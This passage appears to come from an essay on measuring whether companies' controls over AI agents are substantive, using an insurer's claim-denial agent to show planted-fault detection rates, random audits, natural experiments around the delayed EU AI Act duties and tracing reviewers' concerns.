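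Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer critical questions, and that silence is a reason to suspect it of ethics washing, or claiming a commitment to ethics without acting on it. They accept that this inference can be wrong in a particular case, but it may be wrong fairly often. If 60% of companies with substantive controls ignored a researcher's questionnaire, perhaps on legal advice, and 80% of other companies did, silence would lower the probability that a company has substantive controls only from 25% to 20%. Silence towards a regulator would be stronger evidence, because companies with substantive controls rarely ignore one.

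### When more incidents are good news

A company with better controls may report more incidents because it finds more of them. Suppose 100 wrong denials a month reach the insurer's customers and it discovers five. After it improves its review and monitoring, 60 a month reach customers and it discovers 30. Its reported incidents have risen sixfold, although 40 fewer customers a month receive a wrong denial.

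In its guidance, the Justice Department takes a similar view of corporate crime. It tells prosecutors that a crime doesn't by itself prove that a compliance programme failed. If the programme detected the crime in time for the company to correct the problem and report itself, prosecutors should treat this as a strong sign that the programme was working.

Planting faults deliberately can help show whether a rise in discovered errors comes from better detection or more harm. Suppose the insurer's monitoring finds 5 real errors in the first month and 30 in the later one, and catches 5% and then 50% of planted faults. Dividing the errors found by these rates gives an estimated total of 100 errors in the first month and 60 in the later one. The estimates will be too low if planted faults are easier to notice than real ones, which is likely if the person who invents them thinks only of obvious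 faults.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers randomly select pieces of work done by AI systems and record what kind of human review each one received, how severe its defects were and how long they took to find. If an insurer that keeps such records finds more errors with the same amount of review, its AI agent may have become worse. If the insurer finds errors sooner, before customers complain, its monitoring has probably improved.

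So a regulator also shouldn't punish companies simply for having the most reports. An insurer, for example, could meet a target of fewer incidents by no longer looking for them.

### Studies that could settle the question

Researchers would need to study many companies to learn how common substantive controls are. They could follow the same companies while outside pressure rises or falls, for example during the delay to the EU AI Act's duties. Suppose companies facing the postponed duties cut their human review from ten hours per 100 decisions to six, while similar companies that the duties never covered cut theirs from ten to nine. If both groups would have changed their review hours by the same amount without the delay, the delay accounts for three of the four hours cut.

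Researchers could use the same method to test Frimpong's proposition that pressure from regulators produces more visible governance without a matching increase in control. They could count each company's committees and time how long it takes to stop an agent, before the duties begin in December 2027 and again a year later. If the number of committees rose and the stopping time did not fall, the proposition would look much stronger.

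Random audits could replace the invented 25% in the worked example with a real figure. A regulator could choose 200 insurers by lottery and plant the same set of faults at each. If 60 passed, between 24% and 36% of all insurers would probably pass. As in Gujarat, the lottery would also allow a fair comparison with companies that weren't chosen. If the audited insurers caught more planted faults a year later than a random sample of the others, the audit would probably have improved their controls.

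To find out which controls reduce harm, researchers could compare incident rates at companies with and without each control, correcting for differences in detection. But careful companies may both adopt more controls and buy better agents. An experiment inside one company would avoid this problem. The insurer could randomly send half its proposed denials to handlers who see the original photographs and half to handlers who see only the agent's summary. An experienced handler would then decide a sample from each group again.

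Researchers could also trace individual decisions to learn how a control works or fails. They should start with every concern that reviewers raised in a given period and follow each to its end, because starting with changed launches would leave out the warnings that managers ignored. The Justice Department similarly suggests checking companies' hotlines by tracking a report from start to finish. Researchers would also have to ask whether each change would have happened without the concern. If the insurer delayed its agent by a month, early drafts and emails might show whether the reviewers' concern caused the delay or the vendor was late.

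Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows people over time and observes them at work. They also note that most studies up to August 2025 concerned older predictive systems rather than generative AI, so the findings may not carry over to agents. The main obstacle is access, because companies that let researchers in probably have better controls than those that refuse, and a study of volunteers would therefore overstate how common substantive controls are. A regulator with the power to enter any insurer could avoid this bias if it published results for every insurer in its sample, not only those it fined.
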